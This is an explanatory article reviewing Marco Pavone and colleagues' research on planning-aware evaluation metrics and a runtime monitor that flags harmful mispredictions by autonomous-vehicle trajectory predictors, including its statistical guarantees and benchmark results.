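# Marco Pavone's work on task-relevant failure detection for trajectory predictors

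## Why is accuracy alone a poor test of a trajectory predictor?

Self-driving vehicles have to anticipate other road users, and most do it with a chain of software components. Perception turns sensor readings into a list of nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians, with their positions and speeds. A trajectory predictor, now usually a neural network trained on recorded driving, forecasts where each of them will go over the next few seconds. A planner then uses the forecasts to choose a path for the vehicle itself, which researchers call the ego vehicle. A wrong forecast can therefore lead the planner to choose a path it would otherwise have rejected. Wrong forecasts are common because people are hard to predict even in principle, and a network trained on a finite set of recordings adds mistakes of its own.

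Marco Pavone, of Stanford University and the chip company NVIDIA, has argued with several groups of co-authors that engineers should judge a wrong forecast by its effect on the ego vehicle's driving. The size of the error is a poor guide to that effect. A 2022 monitor from this work raises an alarm only when a misprediction makes the planner's outcome worse than expected.

Researchers usually grade a trajectory predictor by its displacement error. They give it the first part of a recorded drive and compare its forecast with what the road user did next. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the forecast and actual positions over the whole forecast, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at its last moment. Many predictors output several possible futures for each road user, often six, and benchmarks then tend to score only the closest one (minADE and minFDE).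 These tests are open-loop, meaning that the recording plays out the same way whatever the predictor outputs, and no vehicle acts on the forecast. In closed-loop testing, the ego vehicle, normally in a simulator, uses the forecasts to plan and then moves, and the testers observe what follows.

A planner compares candidate paths by their planning cost, which rises as the outcome gets less safe or otherwise worse. The cost may combine closeness to other road users, time to a possible collision, distance from the goal, speeding and passenger discomfort. Some of these terms depend on where other people will be, so the forecasts directly affect the cost, but displacement error does not take the cost into account.

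Farid, Veer and colleagues, including Pavone, compare two scenes in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). In both, another car is driving in the lane beside the ego vehicle, and the predictor forecasts that it will stay there. In one scene the car turns right, into the ego vehicle's lane, and the planning cost rises. In the other it turns left, away from the ego vehicle, and the cost falls. Both forecasts are wrong, and if the two turns mirror each other, both have the same displacement error. Only the turn into the ego vehicle's lane endangers anyone. Farid and colleagues call that kind of misprediction task-relevant.

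### Weighting an error by its effect on the plan

Ivanovic and Pavone had made the same criticism a year earlier in *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* (2021) and proposed a remedy. They developed it in a longer paper, *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, released as a preprint in 2021 and presented at a conference in 2022. They set four requirements for a task-aware metric. It should be asymmetric, penalizing a catastrophic error more than a harmless one of the same size. It should reflect the task without depending on a particular method of performing it, which for driving means a particular planner. It should also be efficient enough to compute over large datasets, and it should be interpretable.

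The requirement about planners was aimed at an existing metric, Planning KL Divergence. Philion, Kar and Fidler designed it for object detectors in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020). Their method runs a neural planner twice on the same scene, once with the objects actually present and once with the objects the detector detects. Each run produces a probability distribution over the ego vehicle's position at each future moment. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The score is the sum of the KL divergences between the two runs' distributions over all those moments, so a perfect detector scores zero.

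Planning KL Divergence captures something that accuracy misses. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) compared it with detection accuracy for three detectors on nuScenes, a public dataset of urban driving. The two measures ranked the detectors the same way overall, but their results differed in dense traffic, at intersections and at some speeds. One detector's accuracy was 0.49 when the ego vehicle was standing still and 0.51 when it was creeping forward, but its Planning KL Divergence rose from 0.13 to 1.35.

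Ivanovic and Pavone object that a bad score doesn't show whether the detector or the planner is at fault. The divergence may rise because the detector got worse, or because the planner handles errors badly that a better planner would absorb. Some detectors may also suit some planners better than others. When they wrote, neural planners were also much rarer in real vehicles than older planning methods. The 2020 comparison gives some support to their concern, because the neural planner had no navigation route and so might have had no way to determine whether to turn left or right at an intersection.

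The best argument for component-level metrics such as average displacement error (ADE) is that they don't depend on a planner. When ADE rises on a fixed dataset, the predictor has got worse on that dataset, and teams with different vehicles can compare their results. Any metric that takes the driving task into account loses some of that clarity.

*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which presents a rival metric, identifies a different fault in Planning KL Divergence. It describes scenes in which a detector reports nonexistent objects and the planning cost changes greatly, but the divergence stays small because the chosen path hardly moves. Whether these errors are serious is debatable. By the standard of the two turning cars they barely count, since the vehicle drives the same way, but in a slightly different scene they might have changed the plan.

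Ivanovic and Pavone's solution uses the planning cost without the planner, because many different planners can minimise the same cost. They write the cost as a weighted sum of features such as distance from the lane centre, control effort and closeness to other road users. They learn the weights from human driving using continuous inverse optimal control, which looks for weights that make the recorded human paths locally optimal, meaning that no small change to a path would have lowered its cost.

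With the cost in hand, they take its gradient with respect to each predicted position. The gradient tells how much the cost would change if the forecast put that road user in a slightly different place, and its magnitude is the planning sensitivity. The planning-informed version of any error metric is then

$$\text{PI-metric} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{a=1}^{N} f(a, g)\cdot \text{error}_a$$

where *N* is the number of road users, error*ₐ* is the ordinary error for road user *a*, *g* holds the sensitivities, and *f* turns them into a weight. Several choices of *f* are possible. All of those in the paper start from 1, so an error never counts for less than it did before.

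Their worked example is a simulated head-on encounter, with a cost learned from 64 runs of an existing collision-avoidance program. Another vehicle stands between the ego vehicle and its goal, and there are two forecasts of its motion. One has it veering into the ego vehicle's path and the other has it steering away. Both have an ADE of 0.075 and an FDE of 0.15. The sensitivity is 0.90 for the forecast that veers in, 0.21 for the one that steers away, and 0.57 for what the vehicle really did. The weight here is 1 + max(0, sensitivity of the forecast − sensitivity of the true future):

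- Veering in: 1 + (0.90 − 0.57) = 1.33, so the weighted ADE is 1.33 × 0.075, or about 0.100.
- Steering away: 0.21 − 0.57 is negative, so the weight stays at 1 and the weighted ADE stays at 0.075.

The higher score is 33% above the lower one. The paper reports the gap as "25% higher", but 25% seems to be how far the lower score is below the higher. In another scene, where the other vehicle had little effect on the plan, all sensitivities were near zero and the weighted scores matched the ordinary ones, as they should.

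The paper does not discuss an awkward feature of this example. The other vehicle really is in the way, so a forecast that it will veer in exaggerates the hazard and may cause a needless swerve, while a forecast that it will steer away misses the hazard. The formula penalises the first error but gives the second the minimum weight, because a predicted position well clear of the ego vehicle's path has little influence on the cost. In the example of the two turning cars, the harmful error is of the second kind. So the 2021 metric and the 2022 monitor have the same motivation, but they are sensitive to largely opposite mistakes. A small change to the formula would help. If it used the absolute difference instead of the maximum, the forecast of steering away would get a weight of 1.36, slightly more than the forecast of veering in.

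Ivanovic and Pavone also tried the method on nuScenes, where they learned a six-term cost function from 128 scenes. Paths that minimised it stayed close to the human driver's. The largest deviation in a scene averaged about 0.59 and 0.66 metres along the two axes, compared with 0.63 and 0.70 metres when they left out the term for predicted positions. They then evaluated Trajectron++, a leading predictor of the time. Its most likely forecasts were most accurate for the vehicles that mattered most to the plan, a reassuring result that an overall ADE would not show. Distance was a poor measure of importance, since the people closest to the ego vehicle were often pedestrians on the pavement who had no effect on its path.

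In the abstract, Ivanovic and Pavone promise a better estimate of closed-loop performance, but they did not drive a vehicle with several predictors and check whether the new scores ranked the predictors better than ADE does.

### The competence of the whole system

In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), including Pavone, make the same argument for robots in general when they meet conditions unlike their training data. Machine-learning researchers usually ask how far a model's accuracy drops on such data. Sinha and colleagues think roboticists should ask whether the whole robot can still do its job, because the model is one component among several and its outputs feed decisions that change what the robot meets next.

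Their example is a delivery drone whose vision system fails to recognise unfamiliar kinds of objects. If it misses a strange bird far away, probably nothing happens, but if it misses a nearby tree, the drone may crash. A count of missed detections gives both errors equal weight. At high speed, one missed detection in a single image can also make a collision unavoidable, whereas a slower drone might tolerate sporadic misses. They therefore call for "goal-oriented measures of uncertainty", which would track how uncertainty about one component's output affects the robot's decisions. This is a position paper and reports no experiments, so its argument depends on the examples. Other groups have measured how large the gap between accuracy and driving performance is in practice.

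### Accuracy on recordings and performance on the road

*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct study of this question. The researchers tested eight predictors, ranging from a constant-velocity rule to modern neural networks, in a traffic simulator. They paired each predictor with two planners: RVO, a simple planner that reacts to a single forecast, and DESPOT, which plans under uncertainty. They tested each predictor in 50 scenarios per experiment and computed a driving score that averaged safety, speed and smoothness. They had trained the predictors on data from the same simulator, so a mismatch between real and simulated traffic cannot explain the results.

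ADE on the recorded data had no significant correlation with driving performance. With DESPOT, larger errors even went with better driving, though the researchers sensibly discounted this because they had tested only eight predictors. When they measured the same error in the simulator, while the vehicle was driving on the forecasts, the correlation was much stronger. They call this difference the dynamics gap. A predictor influences how the ego vehicle drives, which influences how other road users respond, so each predictor faces different traffic. A recording cannot reproduce this. By their calculation, the dynamics gap accounts for 77.0% of the mismatch between recorded accuracy and driving performance with RVO, and 70.3% with DESPOT. These shares overlap with the effects of other factors. For instance, allowing for multiple forecasts per road user recovered 70% of the mismatch with RVO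 on its own.

Tran and colleagues also tested the asymmetry that Ivanovic and Pavone had pointed out, by counting errors only for road users who might affect the ego vehicle's plan. The correlation improved by 0.17 with RVO and 0.20 with DESPOT, or about 17% and 12% of the mismatch. This filter is cruder than weighting errors by gradient, so the results may understate what a planning-informed metric can do. Still, they suggest that the idea is right and that its effect is modest. If most of the mismatch arises because recorded traffic does not react, reweighting errors on a recording will not remove that part.

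Displacement error also doesn't measure computation time, which affected driving performance. When DESPOT had to run in real time, the constant-velocity rule, which takes 1 millisecond, scored 0.753 for driving, while HiVT, a neural network that takes 24 milliseconds, scored 0.616. When DESPOT had thirty times as long to compute, their scores were nearly equal, at 0.761 and 0.753.

More recent work supports the same conclusion, with weaker evidence. In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) tested three neural predictors with one planner on 9,059 nuScenes scenarios. For each predictor, they correlated average displacement error (ADE) with driving performance, flipping the sign of ADE so that a positive correlation would mean the vehicle drove better where forecasts were more accurate. The correlations were −0.34, −0.37 and −0.40, so the vehicle tended to drive somewhat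 worse where forecasts were more accurate. Their own score uses a neural network to estimate how critical a scene is, then rewards varied forecasts in critical scenes and accurate ones in simple scenes. It correlated positively with driving performance for all three predictors, at 0.22, 0.27 and 0.18.

These correlations are small, and they compare scenes rather than predictors, so the negative ones need careful interpretation. In slow, crowded traffic, other cars may be easy to forecast while the ego vehicle makes little progress, which alone could produce a negative correlation even if accuracy does no harm. The study shows that a low ADE in a given scene is no sign that the vehicle drove well there, but it does not show that choosing the predictor with the lowest ADE makes a car drive worse.

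In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for whole driving systems. Displacement error in these results is the distance between the ego vehicle's planned path and its recorded one. Across seven systems, that error had a rank correlation of only −0.36 with closed-loop driving score, which is indistinguishable from chance in so small a sample. The system with the lowest error had the second-worst driving score. But another open-loop score, which accounts for collisions, leaving the drivable area and progress along the route, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving across eight systems.

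That score also comes from recorded traffic that does not react. If the result is correct, the choice of metric matters a great deal even without a closed loop, which supports Ivanovic and Pavone's approach more than the findings of Tran and colleagues do. The two studies are hard to reconcile fully because one concerns predictors and the other whole systems. Eight data points from different papers are also weak evidence for a figure as high as 0.90.

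Some evidence also supports using displacement error. Wang, Jiang and colleagues cite a finding by the robotaxi company Waymo that, within one family of models, open-loop loss and closed-loop failures fall together in a regular way as data and computing power grow. This relationship does not hold between families, so a team can learn something from open-loop error when improving one design, but the measure is much less reliable for choosing between designs.

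Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, a survey whose authors include Ivanovic and Pavone, report that planning-aware metrics remain underused and are not standard in benchmarks. They also describe how minADE can reward a predictor for scattering its forecasts widely, because one of them will probably be close to the truth, even though a planner that must respect all of them may find no safe way forward. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) still described displacement error as the main measure in standard open-loop benchmarks. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) evaluates its own predictors that way, but acknowledges that models tuned for such scores may not do best once a planner acts on their predictions. Part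 of the reason displacement error remains standard is that an open-loop score is quick to compute and almost perfectly repeatable, while a closed-loop test can take hours per model, gives results that vary from run to run, and needs a simulator with believable traffic.

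## How does the detector recognise a harmful misprediction, and what does it guarantee?

Benchmarks and simulators grade a predictor before anyone relies on it. The monitor that Farid and colleagues proposed in 2022 works during the drive, and compares each forecast with what happens next. They set three requirements for it:

- **Task relevance.** The monitor should raise an alarm for the car that turns into the ego vehicle's lane, but not for the one that turns away. Needless alarms lead to needless interventions, which make the vehicle less useful.
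- **Independence from the predictor.** Engineers should be able to add the monitor to an existing vehicle without changing the prediction network. The network's designers then don't have to give up accuracy to make its failures easier to detect.
- **A measure of its own quality.** Users should know how often to expect a wrong answer.

Most earlier monitors met only some of these requirements. Some check whether a collision is possible if other road users behave as badly as they can. These monitors respond to danger but tend to be overcautious, because almost any driver in the next lane could deliberately cause a crash. Others detect unusual inputs, whether or not these affect the driving. Some monitors with statistical guarantees need a particular network design, or have guarantees that hold only on data similar to the training data.

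### From forecast to alarm

The monitor needs a predictor that can generate many possible futures and a planner that has a cost function. Each time the vehicle plans, the procedure is as follows:

1. The predictor generates *M* possible futures for each road user.
2. The planner's cost function assigns each future a cost at every moment of the forecast.
3. For each road user and each moment, the monitor sorts the *M* costs from lowest to highest.
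4. When the moment arrives, the vehicle computes the cost again, this time from the positions it now perceives. This is the observed cost.
5. If the observed cost is at least as high as the (*M* − *n*)th smallest predicted cost, the monitor raises an alarm and identifies the road user.

Engineers choose *n* in advance, anywhere from 0 to *M* − 1. With *M* = 100 and *n* = 1, the monitor compares the observed cost with the 99th smallest predicted cost, so it raises an alarm when at most one of the hundred predicted costs is higher. A larger *n* makes the monitor more sensitive.

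The monitor reuses the sampled futures and costs that the planner already needs. On the desktop computer used in the paper, evaluating the cost functions took about 1 millisecond, and the monitor's comparison took less than 0.1 milliseconds.

The monitor can react only once events have begun to diverge from the forecast, so it cannot detect a car's swerve until the swerve begins and the cost rises. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), whose authors include Ivanovic and Pavone, takes a different approach in a warning system for drivers. The system computes a safety score from the forecast itself, such as the predicted distance to the nearest car, and warns the driver when the score is low. The warning can come before anything has gone wrong, but only if the forecast reflects the danger, and a harmful misprediction may not reflect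 it.

### The guarantee

The *M* sampled costs are drawn from the distribution of costs that the forecast implies. Farid and colleagues define a *p*-quantile anomaly as an observed cost in the highest fraction *p* of that distribution. With *p* = 0.05, an anomaly is a cost in the worst 5%. A misprediction that lowers the cost therefore doesn't count, and neither does a bad outcome that the predictor forecast correctly. For example, if many of the sampled futures have a car cutting in, the cost of a cut-in is well within the expected range.

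The monitor can't calculate the exact threshold for an anomaly, because the predicted costs usually follow no simple formula. It estimates the threshold from the samples, and an unlucky set of samples can mislead it. A false positive is an alarm without an anomaly, and a false negative is an anomaly without an alarm. The paper's Theorem 1 limits the rates of both:

$$\text{FPR} \le P(\text{Bin}(M,p) \le n), \qquad \text{FNR} \le P(\text{Bin}(M,p) > n)$$

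Bin(*M*, *p*) is the number of successes in *M* independent trials that each succeed with probability *p*.

In the proof, a sampled cost is extreme if it lies in the top share *p* of the predicted distribution. Each sample is extreme with probability *p*, so the number of extreme samples follows Bin(*M*, *p*).

- **False positive:** The monitor raises an alarm, so at most *n* samples are higher than the observed cost. The observed cost is below the threshold, so every extreme sample is higher than it. Hence at most *n* samples are extreme.
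- **False negative:** The monitor stays silent, so more than *n* samples are higher than the observed cost. The observed cost is itself in the top share *p*, so all of those samples are extreme. Hence more than *n* samples are extreme.

With these formulas, engineers can choose *M* and *n* by calculation, without the examples of failures they usually need to set a monitor's threshold. Farid and colleagues call this data-free calibration. For example, when *M* = 100 and *p* = 0.05, setting *n* = 1 limits false positives to 3.7%, and *n* = 9 limits false negatives to 2.8%.

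No setting gives a strong bound on both false negatives and false positives. A binomial count is either at most *n* or more than *n*, so the two bounds always sum to one, and taking more samples doesn't change that. With *n* = 1 the bound on false negatives is 96.3%, and with *n* = 9 the bound on false positives is 97.2%. A compromise of *n* = 4 gives 44% and 56%, which are both too weak to be useful.

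### Why both errors can still be small

The theorem has to hold wherever the observed cost falls, and the worst place is right at the threshold. Costs further away are much easier to classify. If a share *q* of the predicted distribution is above the observed cost, the probability of an alarm is P(Bin(*M*, *q*) ≤ *n*). For *M* = 100 this gives:

| Share *q* of predicted costs above the observed cost | Alarm probability, *n* = 1 | Alarm probability, *n* = 9 |
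|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 73.6% | almost 100% |
| 5% (the threshold) | 3.7% | 97.2% |
| 10% | 0.03% | 45.1% |
| 20% | almost 0% | 0.2% |

With *n* = 1, the monitor almost always detects a cost in the worst thousandth of the distribution and almost never raises an alarm for one at the edge of the worst tenth. Its mistakes are mostly on costs between these two levels. For example, it misses about a quarter of the costs at the 1% mark, although these are clearly anomalies by the 5% definition.

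Farid and colleagues attribute the summing of the bounds to a limitation of their analysis, "not a fundamental limitation of our detector", and report that both error rates were low in their experiments. The table supports their view for costs far from the threshold. But a sharper analysis would have to assume something about where observed costs fall, because at the threshold the probabilities of an alarm and of no alarm must sum to one.

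If the predictor is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match real frequencies, a cost in the top 5% of the predicted distribution will occur exactly 5% of the time. The compromise of *n* = 4 would then work fairly well, raising alarms for only 0.9% of the costs that are not anomalies and missing about 17% of those that are. However, a monitor is most useful when the predictor is not well calibrated.

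Another way around the problem is to allow a third answer. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) does this for robots in unfamiliar surroundings. Its method compares a robot's average cost over a few trials with a guaranteed range from the robot's training, and classes conditions as harder than in training, no harder, or "unknown". Engineers can set limits on both kinds of error, but doing so produces more "unknown" answers in borderline cases.

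The 2022 monitor could do the same with two thresholds. It could raise an alarm when at most one of the hundred predicted costs is higher than the observed cost, give the all-clear when at least ten are higher, and otherwise do neither. That would limit false alarms to 3.7% and false all-clears to 2.8% at the same time. With a perfectly calibrated predictor, about 8% of checks would produce neither, and the vehicle would need a rule for those cases.

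### An anomaly is not the same as danger

Theorem 1 covers sampling error, that is, whether *M* samples are enough to place the observed cost correctly within the predicted distribution, but not whether that distribution is realistic. For this reason, Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, describe the monitor as "fundamentally linked" to the quality of the robot's predictions.

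A dangerous event therefore may not count as an anomaly, and a harmless one may. Suppose the predictor gives a 10% chance that a car will cut in, and the car does. The resulting cost may well fall outside the top 5% of predicted costs, and then the monitor should not raise an alarm, however dangerous the cut-in is. On a quiet road, where all the predicted costs are low and nearly equal, a slight, harmless rise in cost may count as an anomaly.

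The observed cost also depends on the ego vehicle's perception and movements. The vehicle computes the cost from what it perceives, so a car that its sensors miss adds nothing. Farid and colleagues expect the observed and predicted costs to be similar only if the vehicle roughly follows its plan. If it brakes hard for an unrelated reason, the cost may rise even though every forecast was right.

### How likely is an alarm to be right?

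Theorem 1 limits the joint probability that the monitor raises an alarm and the observed cost is not an anomaly. Farid and colleagues interpret it to mean that, when the monitor raises an alarm, the cost is an anomaly with a probability of at least one minus the false-positive bound. With *n* = 1, that would make at least 96.3% of alarms correct. This doesn't follow from the theorem, because the share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common anomalies are.

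Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 observed costs are anomalies and the other 990 are just below the threshold. The theorem allows false alarms for 3.7% of the 990, or about 37. With that many false alarms, only 10 of 47 alarms, or 21%, would be correct even if the monitor detected all 10 anomalies. This is an extreme case. If the predictor were perfectly calibrated, the paper's interpretation would hold and about 98% of alarms would be correct at *n* = 1, but the theorem does not assume calibration.

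The definitions of the false-positive and false-negative rates also differ from the usual ones. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes joint from conditional probabilities. It defines the false-positive rate as the share of successful runs in which the monitor raises an alarm, and the false-negative rate as the share of failed runs in which it doesn't. The proof of Theorem 1 does bound conditional rates of this kind for *p*-quantile anomalies, because it holds for any fixed observed cost, but it gives no minimum for the share of alarms that are correct.

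The guarantee from Luo and colleagues is probably more useful to a passenger. It limits the share of dangerous situations that occur without a warning, where "dangerous" means that a real safety measure, such as the distance to another car, falls below a chosen level. Their method needs examples of dangerous situations, though as few as 20 can be enough for a 5% limit. Data-free calibration does not need these examples, but its guarantee covers unexpectedly high costs rather than danger.

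### Many checks on every drive

Theorem 1 covers a single check of one road user at one moment, but the algorithm checks every road user at every moment of the forecast and raises an alarm at the first detection. Five road users and four moments require 20 checks. Even if the predictor is perfectly calibrated, each observed cost has a 5% chance of being in the top 5%. If the checks were independent, the chance of at least one anomaly would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Setting *n* = 1 makes the monitor stricter than the 5% definition, but it would still raise an alarm in about 33% of such sets of 20 checks.

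Real checks are correlated, because a car that is unexpectedly close now will probably still be close half a second later. This usually lowers the 64%, though never below the 5% for a single check.

Other researchers have designed guarantees for repeated checks. In *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg and Mannor (2020) describe tests that detect when a trained system starts to perform worse. Farid and colleagues used these tests as a comparison. Greenberg and Mannor set the alarm threshold by resampling whole recorded runs, which preserves the correlations between steps. They can then limit the chance of a false alarm over a chosen number of runs. This method also needs a lot of data. They used up to 10,000 recorded runs, although 300 gave reasonable results in one simulated task.

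*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) limits missed alarms for perception failures. It adapts conformal prediction, a family of methods that use past examples to guarantee an error rate on a new one. The version it adapts covers only a single new example, whereas a monitor makes many correlated checks during a run. But a monitor only has to raise an alarm by the time of the first fault, so the method takes one example from each recorded run, at the moment of its first fault. These examples are independent because the runs are. The resulting limit on missed faults covers a whole run, though it weakens if conditions change after calibration, and it doesn't apply to false alarms.

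Farid and colleagues suggest waiting for several anomalies before raising an alarm, a simpler remedy that they leave to future work. With 20 independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, requiring three anomalies would reduce the chance of a false alarm from 64% to about 8%. Correlation between checks makes this less effective, because one harmless but unusual manoeuvre can produce several anomalies in a row. Waiting also delays the alarm, and the monitor already can't react until the other road user has departed from the forecast.

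## How well did the detector perform in its authors' tests?

Farid and colleagues tested whether the monitor's alarms coincide with mispredictions that a person would call harmful, which Theorem 1 doesn't establish because it covers only unexpectedly high costs. They used nuPlan, a public planning benchmark built from recorded driving. Their own planner drove the ego vehicle through 260 scenarios in which other road users could react to it. The scenarios contained 2,568 prediction horizons, each consisting of one set of forecasts and the few seconds they cover.

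The researchers labelled every horizon by eye, from plots of the predicted and actual paths. They ignored the planning costs and the predictor's probabilities, because some of the monitors being tested use them. They judged that 3.5% of the horizons, or about 90, contained a harmful misprediction.

The forecasts came from Trajectron++, a recurrent neural network that Salzmann, Ivanovic and colleagues, including Pavone, presented in *Trajectron++* (2020). In some tests, its average errors were 60% lower than those of earlier predictors.

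The planner started from a reference path, built a tree of possible manoeuvres and chose the branch with the lowest cost. The cost was a weighted sum of seven terms: time to collision, distance to other road users (adjusted for momentum), distance to the goal, distance from the reference path, speeding, discomfort, and driving against the direction of the lane. Only the first two terms depended on the forecasts.

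### The rival monitors

Farid and colleagues compared their monitor with five others:

- **Likelihood** raises an alarm when another road user reaches a position that the predictor had considered improbable.
- **Time to collision** raises an alarm when the time left before a possible crash falls below a threshold.
- **Hamilton-Jacobi reachability** raises an alarm when another driver who was trying to cause a crash could succeed.
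- **The uniform degradation test** of Greenberg and Mannor looks for a performance drop of the same size at every moment.
- **The partial degradation test**, also theirs, looks for a drop at only some moments.

Farid and colleagues applied both degradation tests to the planning cost. The tests use the correlations between time steps and give less weight to noisy time steps.

The reachability method comes from *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (Leung, Schmerling, Pavone and colleagues, 2020). It calculates in advance every combination of relative position and motion from which the ego vehicle could not be sure of avoiding a collision, even with its best response. Leung and colleagues used it in a controller that let a full-scale car follow its plan until it came close to such a state. They did not design it to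 judge forecasts, which is how this comparison uses it.

### Detection rates and false alarms

Each monitor has an alarm threshold, and a more sensitive setting catches more failures but raises more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of failures caught against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that the monitor gives a higher alarm score to a randomly chosen harmful horizon than to a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0.5 for guessing.

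The table gives each monitor's AUROC and its error rates at its best threshold. The last three columns are calculated from the paper's error rates and its 3.5% share of harmful horizons.

| Monitor | AUROC | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Failures caught, of 90 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farid and colleagues' monitor | 0.946 | 8.4% | 7.9% | 83 | 208 | 29% |
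| Partial degradation test | 0.932 | 18.5% | 5.8% | 85 | 458 | 16% |
| Uniform degradation test | 0.912 | 10.6% | 11.5% | 80 | 263 | 23% |
| Time to collision | 0.864 | 17.3% | 13.7% | 78 | 429 | 15% |
| Reachability | 0.862 | 23.7% | 7.2% | 84 | 587 | 13% |
| Likelihood | 0.693 | 45.9% | 24.5% | 68 | 1,137 | 6% |

The three monitors with the highest AUROC all track the planning cost. The likelihood monitor, which measures only how surprising a movement was, scored far lower. This is good evidence for Pavone's general argument, because the cost identified the harmful cases much better than surprise did even though the labels did not depend on the cost.

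The evidence that this monitor is better than the other two cost-based ones is weaker. Its AUROC is only 0.014 higher than that of the partial degradation test, and an AUROC near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.017 when only 90 cases are harmful. Comparing monitors on the same horizons cancels some of that error. But each scenario supplied about ten horizons, which are probably similar, so the 90 cases carry less information than 90 independent ones. The paper's margin of ±0.002 reflects variation between five trials and doesn't account for which scenarios happened to be in the test.

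The partial degradation test and reachability each caught one or two more failures than the detector, but raised more than twice as many false alarms.

Even so, most of the monitor's alarms were false, because harmless horizons outnumbered harmful ones by about 28 to 1. If harmful mispredictions made up 0.5% of horizons and the error rates stayed the same, about 5% of alarms would be real. That rate might be acceptable if the vehicle slowed slightly at each alarm, but not if it braked hard.

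Farid and colleagues defined the "best" threshold as the point on each ROC curve farthest from the diagonal that represents guessing. This weights the two error rates equally, so in this dataset one missed failure counts as much as about 28 false alarms. They also chose the thresholds using the same labels they used to report the results, which makes all the monitors look somewhat better than they would on new data.

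### Setting the threshold without data

The data-free settings avoid that last problem because the researchers fixed them before looking at any labels. They set the anomaly threshold at the top 5% of predicted costs and used Theorem 1 to build two versions of the monitor, one meant to keep false positives below 5% and the other to keep false negatives below 5%.

The first version had a false-positive rate of 3.4%, within its limit, but missed 28.8% of the failures. The second missed 13.9%, almost three times its limit, and had a false-positive rate of 4.2%. Counted in horizons, the second version caught about 77 failures and raised 104 false alarms, so about 43% of its alarms were real. Many engineers might prefer it to the best threshold, because it missed about six more failures but raised half as many false alarms.

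The theorem limits how often the monitor misses a cost in the top 5%, but the test measured how often it missed events that a person had labelled harmful, many of which did not produce a cost that high. The 13.9% therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, and the 3.4% doesn't confirm it. Farid and colleagues also blame the false-negative rate on the shortage of harmful cases. But each error rate is calculated within its own class, so a shortage makes the false-negative rate less certain without raising it.

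The best threshold treated roughly the top 35% of predicted costs as anomalous. This suggests that the predicted costs were too high overall. With a well-calibrated predictor, about 35% of observed costs would fall in that range, so at least 35% of horizons would set off an alarm. Going by the table, only about 11% did. The forecasts may have been too spread out, or the ego vehicle and the people around it may have avoided trouble by adjusting after the forecast was made. Either way, another combination of predictor and planner would probably need a different threshold. Farid and colleagues suggest using a small labelled dataset to find the right one, which gives up part of the advantage of calibrating without data.

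At the conventional significance level of 0.05, the rival partial degradation test had 3.7% false positives and missed 26.3% of failures, results that are hard to distinguish from those of the monitor's first version. Reachability, another rival, was used at its standard setting, which raises an alarm only when an adversarial driver could force a crash. It missed 48.6% of failures and still had 11.8% false positives. The missed failures were probably cases in which a misprediction spoiled the plan well before a crash became unavoidable.

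Combining the monitors still meant trading missed failures against false positives. Raising an alarm when any of four monitors did (the second version, the two degradation tests and reachability) missed 8.7% of failures but had 15.2% false positives. Requiring all four to agree, with the first version in place of the second, cut false positives to 1.5% but missed 61.6% of failures.

### How the predictor causes errors

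The monitor's design makes two kinds of error likely, and both depend on how confident the predictor is. When the predictor's forecasts are widely spread, some of the sampled futures may already put another vehicle dangerously close. The predicted costs then include very high ones, so a real intrusion doesn't stand out, and the monitor can fail to raise an alarm even if the most likely forecast was badly wrong.

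False alarms are likely when the predictor is very confident and other vehicles are near. The sampled futures and their costs are then almost identical. At close range, a small change in position can noticeably change the cost, so if a car drifts slightly towards the ego vehicle, the resulting cost can exceed every sampled cost even though no one is in danger.

The experiment used only one predictor, Trajectron++, and a different one would produce a different mix of errors. Trajectron++ is now mainly a baseline for newer work. In *Vehicle Trajectory Prediction via Neural Fusion of Multiple EKF-Based Trajectory Candidates* (2026), an added correction step reduces its average displacement error on nuScenes from 0.90 to 0.78 metres. *PRISA* (2026), a study of safety at road junctions, found that another learned predictor, FlowChain, was substantially more accurate than Trajectron++ at every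 site. In *Mind the Noise* (2026), Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues report that Transformer-based predictors are more accurate than recurrent ones.

Better forecasts should leave fewer failures to detect, but they won't necessarily make the remaining ones easier to find. Detection also depends on the format of the predictor's output. DeMo++, the Transformer predictor that Salehi and colleagues tested, outputs six possible paths for each road user, each with a confidence score. Six paths give only six costs, too few to locate the top 5% of a distribution unless the predictor also describes the spread around each path. Farid and colleagues could draw as many samples as they liked from Trajectron++. The monitor did much worse in a later comparison by Nakamura and colleagues, which used another predictor.

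### Searching recordings and deciding when to re-plan

Farid and colleagues also used the monitor to search recordings of human driving for scenes that engineers might want to study or add to a predictor's training data. They took 375 scenarios from nuPlan and 152 from nuScenes, which contained 3,890 prediction horizons and no collisions. The planning cost of a human driver is unknown, so they used a simpler cost with two terms, time to collision and momentum-adjusted distance.

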